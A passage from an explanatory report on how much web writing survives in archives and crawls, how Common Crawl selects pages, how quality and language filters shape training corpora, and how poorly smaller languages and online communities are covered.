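About six in ten of the dead addresses therefore had a copy. The endangered group, nearly a million addresses, is the one collectors can still save. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) reports that the Wayback Machine adds over 1.8 billion addresses a day, but that paywalls, logins, blocked crawlers and script-heavy pages still hinder archiving.

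Older pages fared worse than the sample as a whole. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of only about 38% of those, so about 23% of the 2013 pages were missing from both the live web and the Wayback Machine. Nearly all the dead pages from the sample's last three years had copies, but that was because the Internet Archive had begun importing data from Common Crawl, which is also where Pew got its pages. The figures for those years therefore can't show how many pages the Wayback Machine would have saved on its own.

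An entry in the Wayback Machine doesn't guarantee that the text was saved, either. For 11% of the addresses in the Old Dominion sample, the archive's crawler had never received a success code. Another 6.4 million of the 27.3 million addresses had only one capture, which can't show whether the text later changed. The Internet Archive's analysis also relied on status codes, so some of the pages it counted as alive may have been soft 404s. But it left out smaller web archives, which may hold some of the vanished pages.

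Common Crawl itself holds many of the pages counted as vanished. Pew drew its general sample from pages that Common Crawl had already captured. In that sample, 27% of pages were dead, including 13% that were in the Wayback Machine. The other 14% count as vanished, but a developer could still train a model on their text because Common Crawl's captures still exist. The sample therefore shows how much has gone from the live web, but not how much has gone from the record. Most of the other 4.4 million addresses were presumably links that Pew found on other pages, and Common Crawl may never have fetched those.

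The Internet Archive had the same difficulty when it tried to repeat the Harvard study. Its researchers didn't have the original links, so they collected 88,000 from archived *New York Times* articles published in 2013. They found that 40% of these links were dead, but only about 2% were dead and had no archived copy. They acknowledge that this sample favors pages with copies, because a crawler that saves an article is also likely to follow its links.

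### Pages that were never captured

A page that no crawler fetched cannot appear in a sample drawn from a crawl or an archive. The Old Dominion study, for example, includes no pages that vanished without a copy, because every address in it came from the Wayback Machine. Samples built from links, like Harvard's, can include pages without a copy, but only pages that somebody thought worth citing. To find out how much writing has disappeared without trace, researchers need a list of pages that does not depend on crawlers or citations.

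In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) checked 1,000 addresses from each of four sources in late 2010 and early 2011. Archives or search engines had a copy of 98% of the pages that people had recently bookmarked on the site Delicious, 91% of those in a web directory and 78% of those from search engines. The fourth source was Bitly, a link-shortening service. The researchers made up random short codes and noted where the valid ones led, and only 35% of those pages had a copy. The Bitly method comes closest to finding obscure pages, since nobody had to recommend or rank them. All four figures somewhat overstate lasting preservation because they include temporary copies that search engines kept at the time.

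A site's own list of its pages, called a sitemap, is another independent source. Hale, Blank and Alexander (2017), in *Live versus Archive*, used the sitemap of the travel site TripAdvisor to find every London attraction on the site. They estimated from the date of each attraction's first review that at least 1,406 had pages by May 2013. The Internet Archive's collection of .uk sites held 340 of them, or at most 24%. The attractions with archived pages had on average 928 more reviews than attractions overall, and higher ratings. So the archive had mostly missed the less popular places, whose pages are also the least likely to have a substitute elsewhere. The researchers made their list in 2015, so it left out pages that TripAdvisor had already deleted.

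It is also possible to estimate the number of missing pages without a list, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch another batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, applied the idea to 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021. Pages disappear between crawls, so the researchers modeled the overlap between two crawls as:

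overlap = c × αᵗ

Here c is the share of reachable pages that one crawl captures, α is the share of pages that survive for a year, and t is the number of years between the crawls. The best fit was c = 0.46 and α = 0.73. With these values, crawls one year apart should share about 34% of their pages, and crawls two years apart about 25%. Extrapolating to a gap of zero gives 46%, so each crawl missed more than half of the reachable pages. The survival rate implies that pages have a half-life of about 2.2 years.

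The method assumes that a crawler is equally likely to pick any reachable page. Real crawlers tend to find the same well-linked pages, which increases the overlap between crawls and makes a crawl look more complete than it is. The estimate also leaves out any page that no link leads to.

A better sample would follow pages from the day they appear. Pew did this for Twitter posts in a separate part of its study. It collected 3,000 new public posts every half hour for seven weeks in spring 2023 and checked daily until mid-June whether they were still visible. By the end, 18% were gone, and half of the posts that were ever removed had disappeared within six days. A monthly crawl would have missed many of them. About 6% of all the posts disappeared and later came back.

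Researchers could collect new web page addresses from sitemaps, news feeds and random short links, save the text immediately, and check the live web and the archives at regular intervals. The saved text would let them measure content drift as well as link rot. They would also need hosting companies to supply random samples of the new pages on their servers, since no public list includes the pages that nobody has linked to.

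## Which pages do crawls collect, and which reach a training corpus?

Crawlers find pages mostly through links, so they miss many small sites and take only part of many large ones. People who build training corpora then discard most of what the crawlers collect, partly by using software that scores how useful the writing looks.

Common Crawl is the best crawl to examine because its methods are largely public and many developers depend on it. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data, according to Mozilla Foundation research that Common Crawl cites. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, but leading companies increasingly keep the details of their training data secret.

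### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl selects the pages for each crawl from a database of known addresses. The database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, according to staff interviews reported in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). A monthly crawl fetches two to three billion of them. New addresses come from links found in earlier crawls, a small exploratory crawl before each main one, and sitemaps.

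Since 2017, Common Crawl has ranked domains mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a domain by following links from the rest of the web. To compute it, Common Crawl adds up one fraction for every other domain:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(u, v) over all other domains u

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain u to domain v. Suppose 1,000 domains link to a university, giving it a score of 1,000. If the university links to a student's poetry site that nobody else links to, the poetry site scores 1 for the university and ½ for each of the 1,000 domains that link to the university, for a total of 501. If its only link came instead from a blog that two other domains link to, it would score 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. A site with no incoming links scores zero.

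Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank, the method associated with Google's search engine, because harmonic centrality is harder for spammers to manipulate. A page's PageRank depends on the PageRank of the pages that link to it, so spam sites can raise one another's scores by linking to each other. With harmonic centrality, a spammer who sets up 100 new domains adds at most 100 to a site's score, which is very little on a web with tens of millions of domains.

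Every page starts with the score of its domain, so a little-known page on a popular site starts with a higher score than the front page of an obscure one. Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained the remaining steps in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The software adds a little to a page's score for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it never has. It subtracts a little for every day since it last encountered the address, and a set amount if the last fetch returned an error or an unchanged page. Then it drops addresses that score below a threshold, sorts the rest by score, and takes them in order, up to a limit for each domain.

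Common Crawl also deliberately limits how many of a domain's addresses enter the database, based on the domain's centrality. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk". About half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one, which helps researchers who study how pages change but leaves less room for new pages.

### How the chance of capture differs between sites

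A page's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in a given collection. Common Crawl's rules give pages on different sites very different probabilities. For example, suppose a web consists of one well-known newspaper with 10,000 pages and 100 small sites with 100 pages each. The crawler fetches 6,000 of the newspaper's pages before it reaches the limit. It finds only 20 of the small sites and fetches all their pages.

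| | Pages on the web | Pages captured | Inclusion probability | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Small sites | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 25% |

The newspaper published half the pages on this web but supplies three quarters of the crawl. A researcher who knew the probabilities could correct an estimate, such as how often people used a word, by dividing each count by its probability, since 6,000 / 0.6 and 2,000 / 0.2 both equal 10,000. This wouldn't recover the writing on the other 80 small sites.

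Nobody can calculate these probabilities in full for the real web. Servers generate many pages on request, so the web has no total number of pages, as Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh pointed out in reply to Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* Researchers can still compare a crawl with an independent list of sites.

The Slovak domain registry publishes such a list, with all 493,505 registered .sk domains. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 of them at random and checked for them in Common Crawl's three crawls from July to September 2026. The crawls had recorded only 2,254. Some registered domains have no working site, but even among the 7,787 that responded to a request, the crawls had recorded only 2,010 (26%). Blocking explains little of the gap, because under 3% of the missing sites that responded refuse Common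 Crawl's crawler. Some of the others probably hold no writing, such as domains that somebody has bought but not used, so Common Crawl likely missed less than 74% of the Slovak sites that do.

Across whole national domains, Lawenda's lists from the same months covered 23.7% of registered domains in Slovakia, 22.7% in the Czech Republic, 18.3% in Hungary and 13.4% in Germany. The share of registered names that host a real site may differ between countries, so these figures don't show that Common Crawl neglects Germany.

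Sites already within Common Crawl's reach are much more likely to be collected. Paris and colleagues found that about 40% of domains form a permanent core, and estimated that a single crawl catches roughly 78% of the remaining, changing group. The core would then make up 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78), or about 46%, of one crawl, only slightly more than its share of the domains within reach. The difference between sites within reach and sites that never appear is far larger than the difference between the core and the changing group.

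Common Crawl can't capture some pages at all, and may capture others only in part. Nagel told Hugo (2023, *Mixture of questions*) that it finds addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps. It therefore can't find a discussion that members read only after logging in. At a paywall, it receives what a visitor without a subscription would. It stores the HTML that the server sends, so if a script loads the text afterwards, the capture may be almost empty. Facebook and other big social networks have long blocked the crawler.

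### What the limits cut from large sites

The per-domain limits affect large sites more than small ones. In the discussion with Behrendt, Nagel recalled that the crawl contained a few hundred thousand YouTube pages, a tiny fraction of the site. Little writing is lost there, because the crawler doesn't save the videos anyway. But a newspaper with decades of articles can have more pages than the limits allow.

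*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) estimated how many good pages Common Crawl leaves unfetched in this way. Common Crawl publishes how many addresses it knows and how many it fetched for each host (a full site name, such as blog.example.org). Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, combined these counts for 5.7 million hosts with the results of GneissWeb, a quality filter from IBM. Ostendorff assumed that the filter would keep the same share of a host's unfetched pages as of its fetched pages.

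On that assumption, the crawl of February and March 2024 missed about 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Half of them were on hosts where the crawler had fetched less than a fifth of the known pages. National and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories stood out among the losses. Sites ending in .uk made up 6.1% of hosts but 23% of the missing pages. Five other crawls from 2021 to 2024 showed losses on a similar scale. Nobody has checked the quality of the unfetched pages, and some may have appeared in other crawls.

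Most hosts in the data were almost fully crawled, like the small sites in the example. A small site that Common Crawl has discovered may therefore be almost completely captured, while a large news archive has gaps throughout.

Ranking by centrality also makes a crawl less varied. Ostendorff simulated crawls limited to a tenth of the available pages. The crawler collected pages from 223 top-level domains (address endings such as .sk or .org) when it took the most central hosts first, compared with 422 when it took hosts in random order. The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it can't show how many new sites each approach would have discovered.

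### What a crawl contains

Famous sites still don't make up most of a typical crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026, which averaged 2.74 billion captures each. They counted a capture as usable if extraction software could get at least 500 characters of main text from it, about a short paragraph. By that standard, 58% were usable, or about 1.59 billion per crawl. The rest included login pages and pages with little besides menus.

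The researchers also ranked the domains in Common Crawl's link graph by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. A domain's share of total PageRank can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend there.

| Tier | Share of domains | Share of usable pages | Share of PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| Upper-middle | 0.009% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Middle | 0.09% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
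| Lower-middle | 0.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Bottom | 9% | 28.3% | 15.4% |
| Tail | 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% |

The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Vimeo and the European Union's site. The figures for an average crawl work out to roughly 74,000 usable pages for each of these domains and seven or eight for each domain in the tail. Much of that difference must reflect the size of the sites, so the gap doesn't measure bias.

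Whether a crawl contains too much or too little of the top tier depends on the comparison. Somebody clicking links at random would spend 30% of the time on top-tier domains, which supply only 4% of usable pages. By that standard, the crawl has too few of their pages. Common Crawl says highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented" because its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. But compared with everything people have published, the crawl probably has too little from small sites, since so many of them are missing entirely.

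About two thirds of the usable pages came from the bottom and tail tiers, and the share had reached 70.5% by August 2026. These tiers include pages from a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. The AI-written share is highest in the tail, so newer captures are a poor substitute for older ones from the same kinds of sites. Common Crawl's older captures already contain many pages by small businesses and clubs, so a collector who wants to add something new would do better to look for sites without incoming links and the missing parts of large news archives.

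### What earlier studies of web archives found

Archives built for readers have long had similar gaps. *Live versus Archive*, the 2017 study of TripAdvisor's London attractions, found that popular places were much more likely to have an archived page. Ainsworth and colleagues found that between 8% and 63% of web addresses had more than ten archived copies, depending on where the addresses came from, while many had none. An archive can therefore grow by billions of captures without covering many more pages.

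*Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) compared several archives and found that the Internet Archive held 79% to 98% of the addresses, depending on the sample. The samples included addresses people had requested from the Wayback Machine, so they leaned towards pages somebody already knew about. The smaller Catalan, Icelandic, Taiwanese and Portuguese archives covered their own languages well.

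These studies describe archives as they were ten or more years ago, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to today's archives. Lawenda's sample is much newer and doesn't depend on links or on what people remembered to look up. However, it covers only one small country and one crawler, and counts domains rather than pages.

### What corpus builders remove

Corpus builders remove duplicates and usually keep only certain languages, and the most popular corpora are English only. Within a language, the filters for quality and offensive language most affect whose writing reaches the model.

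*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods used to build four well-known corpora. The table summarizes those methods and includes a detail about The Pile from Baack.

| Corpus | How the builders judged quality | What they did about offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Used pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the post scored at least 3 | Used a blocklist |
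| The Pile (EleutherAI) | Compared Common Crawl pages with pages popular on Reddit | Mostly documented it and left it in |
| ROOTS (BigScience) | Used rules against repetition, page code and text written for search engines | Removed documents with a high share of flagged words |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | Used rules, some of them from earlier corpora | Used classifiers and rules |

A blocklist is the simplest filter. Google built C4 from the April 2019 crawl and removed every page containing any word from a public list of "bad words". The list is mainly meant to catch pornography, but a page of sexual-health advice could easily contain one of the words. Baack reports that the filter also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. ROOTS used a milder version, in which a single flagged word would not have been enough to remove a long document.

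Some builders also use simple rules about form, such as keeping only lines that end with a punctuation mark. This removes menus and buttons, but it would also remove most lines of a poem and many chat messages.

Quality classifiers are harder to inspect. To make one, developers collect examples of writing they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and examples of ordinary web text. The classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups and scores each new page. Developers keep the pages that score above a threshold, which they can raise or lower to get a corpus of the size they want. EleutherAI chose the threshold for The Pile's web text based on the size it wanted.

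The score therefore measures how much a page resembles the examples, not how well written or informative it is. Earlier research summarized by Desai and colleagues found that such filters systematically remove more text by some groups, including people from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". Their style or subjects may be less like Wikipedia's. Baack similarly criticizes the use of Reddit votes, because Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group.

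A strict threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in the share of pages kept. Suppose city and village newspapers have equal numbers of pages, and the village pages score half a standard deviation lower on average. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and builders keep the highest-scoring half of all pages, they keep about 60% of the city pages and 40% of the village pages. If they keep only the top tenth, they keep about 14% of the city pages and 6% of the village pages. With the same classifier, the stricter threshold raises the ratio of city to village pages from 1.5 to about 2.4.

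### What current filters favor

The evidence about poorer and rural writers comes from older filters, which many corpus builders have since replaced. FineWeb-Edu, published with Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus, selects pages for educational value. The classifier for DCLM, another widely used corpus, was trained partly on posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These newer filters may treat village newspapers differently, but neither was designed to find good records of local life, and a report on a parish meeting is unlikely to resemble a lesson or a simple explanation.

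Ostendorff tested ten current classifiers, including a faster version of FineWeb-Edu, on about three million pages from 532,628 hosts. Differences between hosts, rather than between pages on the same host, accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. A score threshold therefore tends to remove much of a site at once. If a community writes mainly on one forum and that forum scores low, filtering could remove most of the community's text.

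The classifiers also disagreed about which hosts were good. A correlation of 1 would mean that two filters rank hosts identically, and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between a classifier's ranking and the share of each host's pages that GneissWeb kept was about 0.53 for two of the classifiers from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's corpus, and 0.29 for FineWeb-Edu's. It was −0.06 for DCLM's, so that ranking was almost unrelated to GneissWeb's.

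Much of the disagreement may come from language. DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while Nemotron's quality classifier scored English hosts higher, at 0.49 versus 0.37. These results show that a classifier's score can depend heavily on something other than quality. They don't mean that DCLM contains a lot of non-English text, because builders normally apply its classifier only to English text.

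Ostendorff didn't examine who wrote the pages, so the results can't confirm that current filters remove the same people's writing as older ones did. But they give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Because the filters disagree so much, one builder may reject a page that another would want.

### What builders gain from filtering

Builders accept these losses because filtering gives them a better model for the same amount of computing. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested this by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the selection of web pages, and measuring average accuracy on 23 tasks.

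| Selection of pages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8% |
| Half from central hosts, half from peripheral ones | 41.4% |
| Link position combined with DCLM's quality classifier | 43.8% |

The researchers measured a host's centrality by how often it lies on the shortest path of links between two other hosts. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia ranked near the top, and a personal writing site and a small dance-film company near the bottom. Pages from central hosts improved results on symbolic reasoning by 1.4 points over random selection. Pages from peripheral hosts improved results on factual knowledge and commonsense questions. The differences are small and come from small models, but they suggest that peripheral hosts contain useful facts that central ones lack.

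Ostendorff describes an earlier experiment with Craw4LLM, a crawling method that uses a quality classifier to decide which pages to fetch next. The researchers simulated crawls within a collection of 900 million pages and compared the resulting models with one trained on an ideal selection. Models reached 69.5% of the ideal model's performance when the crawler chose pages by the number of links to them, 78.1% when it chose at random, and 95.3% when it followed the classifier. Badoni and colleagues report that Craw4LLM matched the performance of a conventional crawl with only 21% as many pages.

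Developers have a strong case for using a classifier to select training text. A developer who can train on only a tenth of the available text has to leave out the rest, and a classifier clearly chooses better than random selection. But rare material barely affects average test scores, so an archivist can't use those scores to decide whether to keep a village newspaper.

### Which losses are permanent

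Developers can redo both extraction and filtering as long as the raw captures survive. For example, Ostendorff had GneissWeb results for a 2017 crawl, although GneissWeb dates from 2025.

A published corpus usually contains only the text that passed the filters, so it can't replace the original captures. Desai and colleagues point out that people have copied C4 so many times that its text is unlikely to disappear. But those copies preserve only the pages that C4's builders kept, and the pages they rejected could be lost if the April 2019 crawl is not preserved.

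Filtering can't recover a page that no crawler fetched. The evidence that the page existed may also be lost, because Common Crawl's database of addresses isn't public, and an address is removed if the crawler hasn't seen it for 13 months. The published figures give only the number of known addresses for each host, so collectors can't use them to find the pages. Archiving the list of unfetched addresses would take far less storage than archiving the pages, and other collectors could use the list to fetch the pages while they are still online.

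The same difference matters for proposals to put quality classifiers into the crawler. Ostendorff suggests fetching three pages from each host and then crawling the hosts with the best samples more deeply. In simulations with small budgets, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. A developer collecting text for one model would have good reason to do it. But three pages are a rough guide, since the correlation between their quality and that of the host's other pages was 0.53. A forum's discussions might never be captured because the crawler happened to fetch its rules, login page and member list.

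Ostendorff acknowledges this risk and suggests reserving part of the budget for broader exploration. In Slovakia, for example, Lawenda's sample implies that about 285,000 working .sk domains were missing from the three crawls. Fetching up to 50 pages from each would add at most about 14 million captures, or roughly half a percent of an average crawl. Many of those pages would be worthless, and the approach needs a list of registered domains, which the Polish, Czech, Hungarian and German registries don't publish. But for a country that does publish one, a crawler could give every registered site some chance of capture with very little extra crawling.

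## How well are smaller languages and communities covered?

Common Crawl collects about as many pages in Basque, which has 750,000 speakers, as in Tamil, which has 85 million. For many languages, crawlers fetch few pages, software labels some of those pages as another language, and much of what remains is machine translation. Even more text is missing from communities that write mainly in forums and on social media.

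### Pages and speakers

Common Crawl labels each page's language using Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), which can recognize 160 languages. For the July 2026 crawl, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) lists 40.6% of pages as English, 1.3% as Turkish, 0.70% as Persian and 0.65% as Arabic. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives shares for 30 languages in an earlier 2026 crawl, along with numbers of speakers. The table's last column applies some of those shares to a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, the size given in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

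| Language | Speakers | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 million | 1.15% | 2,500 |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 0.038% | 2,300 |
| Basque | 750,000 | 0.049% | 1,400 |
| German | 135 million | 5.98% | 970 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 41.06% | 600 |
| Arabic | 370 million | 0.65% | 39 |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 13 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% | 5 |
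| Guarani | 6 million | 0.001% | 4 |
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% | 3 |

Coverage depends more on whether people write online in a language than on how many people speak it. Icelandic and Basque, for example, have few speakers but are well covered. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being mostly in English. They also warn that the language detector CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which would make some of the smallest figures too low.

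The imbalance grows when developers turn pages into datasets. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Arabic speakers make up 4.1% of the world's population, but Arabic makes up 0.7% of Common Crawl and 0.2% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

English may be less dominant on the web than it is in Common Crawl. Hindi makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026). But OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Hindi at 3.8% of all web pages and English at 20%. If that is right, Hindi's share of Common Crawl is about a nineteenth of its share of the web. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.6%, though it counts websites rather than pages. It is therefore unclear whether Common Crawl has so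 little Hindi mainly because it missed Hindi pages or because few were written.

People tend to get better results from models in languages with a larger share of web text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Developers also put more work into the large languages after pretraining, so the amount of text can't explain the whole difference. Newer models are narrowing the gap between large and small languages.

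### Pages that crawlers don't reach

Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains that each crawl starts from a list of seed domains. Pages in a language with few sites have few places that might link to them, so a crawler that finds and ranks sites by their links puts those pages at a disadvantage, even if its rules ignore language.

For *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic, English, Danish, and Korean*, Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle (2019) took addresses from web directories, followed links two levels deep, kept the live pages in each language, and checked whether any public archive had a copy.

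| Language | Pages checked | Share with an archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 146,526 | 73% |
| Arabic | 300,646 | 54% |
| Korean | 9,482 | 42% |
| Danish | 105,350 | 40% |

Denmark and South Korea are rich countries where more than nine in ten people were online, so poverty can't explain these gaps. The Danish figure is misleadingly low because Denmark's national archive is closed to the public and could not be included in the check. Among pages listed in DMOZ, a directory that volunteers edited, the rate was about 90% or higher in all four languages. Being on a list that crawlers used seems to have mattered more than a page's language.

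The gap between Arabic and English has since narrowed, at least for news. WS-DL's *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic and English News Stories* (2025) sampled 4,116 stories from the sitemaps of four Arab news sites. Archives had copies of 24% of the Arabic stories and 47% of the English ones published from 1999 to 2013. For 1999 to 2022, the rates were 53% and 58%. But the Arabic coverage depends almost entirely on the Internet Archive. Other archives had copies of only six of the 2,684 Arabic stories, and the Internet Archive had those six too.

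Small languages have worse coverage than Arabic. *Infini-News* (2026) found months when some languages had only one publisher or none in Common Crawl's separate crawl of news sites. A historian using that crawl to study such a language would find gaps that don't reflect what people published.

Speakers of a language can improve its coverage by suggesting websites to crawl. Common Crawl began asking volunteers for sites in languages other than English in October 2024, and by September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, describes a similar effort for African languages, in which 85 contributors in 19 countries picked 700 addresses in 34 languages. The next crawl had 343,000 more African-language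 pages than the one before, and the number of pages in Setswana rose by 279%. Crawls vary anyway, so the campaign may not have caused the whole increase. But collecting 700 addresses takes little work, and I know of no easier way to add pages that an ordinary crawl would miss.

### Pages with the wrong language label

Corpus builders use software to sort pages by language, and a page with the wrong label rarely reaches the right corpus. The lab Data Science for Social Impact gives the example of a Hausa page labeled as Arabic. Common Crawl's labels cover only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The lab's figure for all African languages, 0.057% of pages, therefore leaves out any page in the others.

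*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software identifies the language of web text. More than 80 volunteers marked the language of lines from web pages, which gave 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. The researchers scored eight programs by F1, which falls when a program misses lines in a language or wrongly assigns other lines to it. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 93 out of 100 on Bible translations but 69 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tests cover different languages, but Bibles also make up most of GlotLID's training text for rare languages, so the higher score is a poor guide to how it performs on the web. Even 69 is probably too high, because the researchers used existing programs to find pages for the volunteers to mark, which left out pages that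 no program recognized.

Even when a language identifier rarely makes mistakes, most of the text it labels as a small language can be in other languages. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' combined tests, GlotLID gave any given language's label to an average of 0.006% of the text in other languages. At that rate, about 132,000 pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion would be wrongly labeled as Guarani. About 22,000 pages, or 0.001% of the crawl, are in Guarani, so only one in seven pages with the Guarani label would be correct. For a language with 1% of the crawl, or 22 million pages, the same number of errors would be about 0.6% of the pages with its label.

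In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers read samples from 205 single-language collections in five widely used datasets. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. The volunteers could often spot bad text without knowing the language well, so a brief human check would have caught much of it.

Builders can reduce these errors by requiring two programs to agree. The Pretoria lab did this with a shortlist of 892,000 pages and kept 109,062. This makes the corpus cleaner but also discards real pages that either program failed to recognize.

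### Machine translation

Even a correctly labelled page may be machine-translated. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one apparent translation elsewhere on the web. They found that 57% belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. Translations in these larger sets were of lower quality, which suggests that software produced many of them. The problem was worst in languages with little text online, where such translations made up a large part of all the web text in the language. Much of the material seemed to be low-quality English writing translated in bulk, probably to earn advertising money.

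The 57% comes from a study of sentences that had translations, although people sometimes quote it as the machine-translated share of the whole web. The study inferred machine translation from quality rather than observing it.

Because of machine translation, a capture date before ChatGPT is weaker evidence of human writing in some languages than in others. Google Translate launched in 2006 but added Kinyarwanda only in 2020 and Guarani in May 2022. A Guarani page captured in 2019 is therefore unlikely to be Google's output, while a Spanish page from the same year could be. Other translation services added languages at different times, so a collector could list the earliest date for each language across services.

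### What newer corpora changed

Recent corpora cover many more languages than earlier ones. FineWeb2, which Hugging Face released in full in 2025, has text in more than 1,000 languages. It uses GlotLID to sort text from almost 100 Common Crawl crawls by language, with separate filter settings for each. The second release from HPLT, a European project, draws on crawls from both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl and covers 193 languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers more than 2,000.

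These counts are a poor guide to how much text each language has. The Pretoria lab combined FineWeb2, HPLT and other sources into a collection of 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of it. Another 173 languages have under a million tokens each, or less than about eight to ten novels' worth of text, and together they make up 0.1% of the collection.

The text is also narrow in subject. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that most of the available training data for poorly served languages is religious, and that GlotLID tends to pick out religious text from web pages. State media are another large source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that they supplied 17.8% of FineWeb2's Uyghur pages, compared with 1.0% of its Russian and 0.2% of its Chinese pages. More than half of those Uyghur pages came from outlets under state control.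 A model trained on this corpus would learn a good deal of its Uyghur from official accounts, so even a few thousand pages of ordinary Uyghur conversation would be disproportionately useful.

### Forums, comments and social media

Most ordinary conversation online is on sites that crawlers handle badly. YouTube, for example, loads its comments with a script, so Common Crawl's captures generally lack them. *GENDIS* (2026) used a language model to label the languages in YouTube comments from three countries. Swahili appeared in 51% of the Kenyan comments, Hindi in 46% of the Indian ones, and Yoruba in 12% of the Nigerian ones. The researchers chose the comments to study how people discuss gender, so the figures don't describe YouTube as a whole. But they suggest that people who read a mostly English web still write a lot in their own languages.

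Comments also mix languages, which leads the software to make more mistakes. *GENDIS* reports that its model had trouble separating Swahili from Somali and from Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English from Nairobi. A filter that requires each page to be in one language would probably reject the pages that best record how people in Nairobi write.

Posts disappear at different rates in different languages. In the Pew study of Twitter, more than 40% of posts in Turkish or Arabic were no longer visible within three months, compared with 18% of posts overall. In most cases across the whole sample, the account had become private or no longer existed. Some writers presumably removed their posts on purpose, perhaps for their own safety, so collectors shouldn't assume that every lost post ought to have been saved.

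Collectors need to copy forums and question sites while they are still active. Writers usually have no say in a closure, and there may be too little time to copy a site once its closure is announced. Yahoo announced on 5 April 2021 that it would close Yahoo Answers, which had been open since 2005 and had editions in several languages, including Indonesian and Vietnamese. It shut the site down on 4 May, so volunteers from Archive Team, a group that copies sites in danger, had about four weeks to save what they could. Large sites take longer than that to copy, and the owner of a small forum may give no notice at all.

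### Who decides how a language is used

Some communities want models to be trained on more text in their language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) argues that models will be less useful to people in poorer countries if their languages are missing from the training data. Other communities want authority over their language data before anyone trains on it, and some want both.

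The best-known statement of the second position is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE has four parts:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how their work supports the community.
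- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

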